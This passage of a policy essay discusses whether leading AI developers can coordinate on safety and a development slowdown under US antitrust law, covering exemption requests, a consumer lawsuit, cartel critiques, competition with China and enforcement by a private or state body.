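Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and suggested in a footnote that this could mean mediation or antitrust waivers. According to Business Today, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies did not need a waiver to work together on safety. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Lehane compared their work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades.

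Both men may be right, because they seem to be talking about different things. Lehane was defending talks about safety and standards. Amodei's second step also includes limits on the rate of progress, which carry far more legal risk. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Some of them evidently doubted that existing law would allow such a slowdown.

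Antitrust officials make a similar distinction. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which federal agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Sharing details of model weaknesses or incidents resembles this, while discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development is closer to what competitors are not allowed to do.

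Current and former officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit genuine safety work. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller likewise thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the argument about a waiver suggests.

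Guidance would help less than a law because it doesn't stop private lawsuits. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and uses his mention of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. It doesn't claim that their safety concerns are false.

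The case may fail, since publicly agreeing with an essay falls short of making a binding plan. But it still gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, which makes those promises harder to enforce. A bill by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt the sharing of data about biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The exemption would protect an incident exchange but not an agreement on the speed of AI development.

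### A cartel of leading companies?

Some critics think the leading developers are using safety as an excuse to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. *Incumbent Advantage* argues that if the White House Accord's measures become law, a possibility the Accord mentions, smaller companies and developers that release their models openly would have to pay for staff and committees that the signatories already have.

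David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would show they were seeking regulatory capture. OpenAI paused some training in September, and Anthropic delayed its next training run in November. These moves partly answer Sacks because they came at some cost to the companies, whereas a price cartel raises its members' profits from the start.

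A company with a real safety concern can also use safety rules against its rivals. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts points to a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Developers could make this harder by applying the strictest rules only to the most capable models, letting newcomers join on equal terms, and leaving decisions about penalties to people who don't work for a competitor. Critics would have good reason to suspect an agreement that did none of this.

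### Would a slowdown help China?

Sacks and others also argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will catch up. Amodei accepts that this limits what democracies can do alone, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead. He therefore also wants agreements with authoritarian governments. One of the hardest to reach would be a speed limit on self-improving AI that binds both sides. ABC News quotes his argument that slowing down in this way "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" and could make AI much safer.

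In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because the follower at first makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader can therefore stop for longer than its six-month lead suggests without being caught. But in some of Gan's examples, rules that make the leader's own development safer raise the total risk of catastrophe, because the follower catches up late in the race, when models are most dangerous.

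Stopping the follower from copying the leader would give the leader more time, so developers could combine a slowdown with better protection of their models and research. The agreement would still not last indefinitely. The six-month lead is also an assumption, and if the true lead is two months, the leader has much less time to spend on safety.

### Can only a state enforce an agreement?

Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts argues that the leading developers have already shown they lack the incentives to keep AI safe, and favours regulation before models are released. The history of industry self-regulation supports this view. The nuclear operators' programme, whose inspectors were backed by a government regulator, was more successful than the chemical industry's, which had no such backing.

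Altman's reply is partly practical. He reportedly told employees that a standards body would have to be set up without relying on the US government to lead. The administration had already failed to agree on the executive order the companies wanted, and Trump described the industry's approach after the Accord as "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. People involved in the plan for a standards authority also doubted that the federal centre for AI standards had the technical capacity and money to test the most advanced models, according to Prothom Alo.

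A private body could do the technical work while a government imposes the penalties, as in the nuclear industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) argues that the success of a regulator modelled on FINRA will depend on its design. For enforcement, the most important design choice is probably whether developers can leave without losing anything. If they can, the body can publish standards and give advice, but it can't punish a member that would rather race.

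The federal task force could recommend compulsory membership. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. Ferguson, who has called the companies' request for an exemption moat-digging, is one of the task force's leaders.
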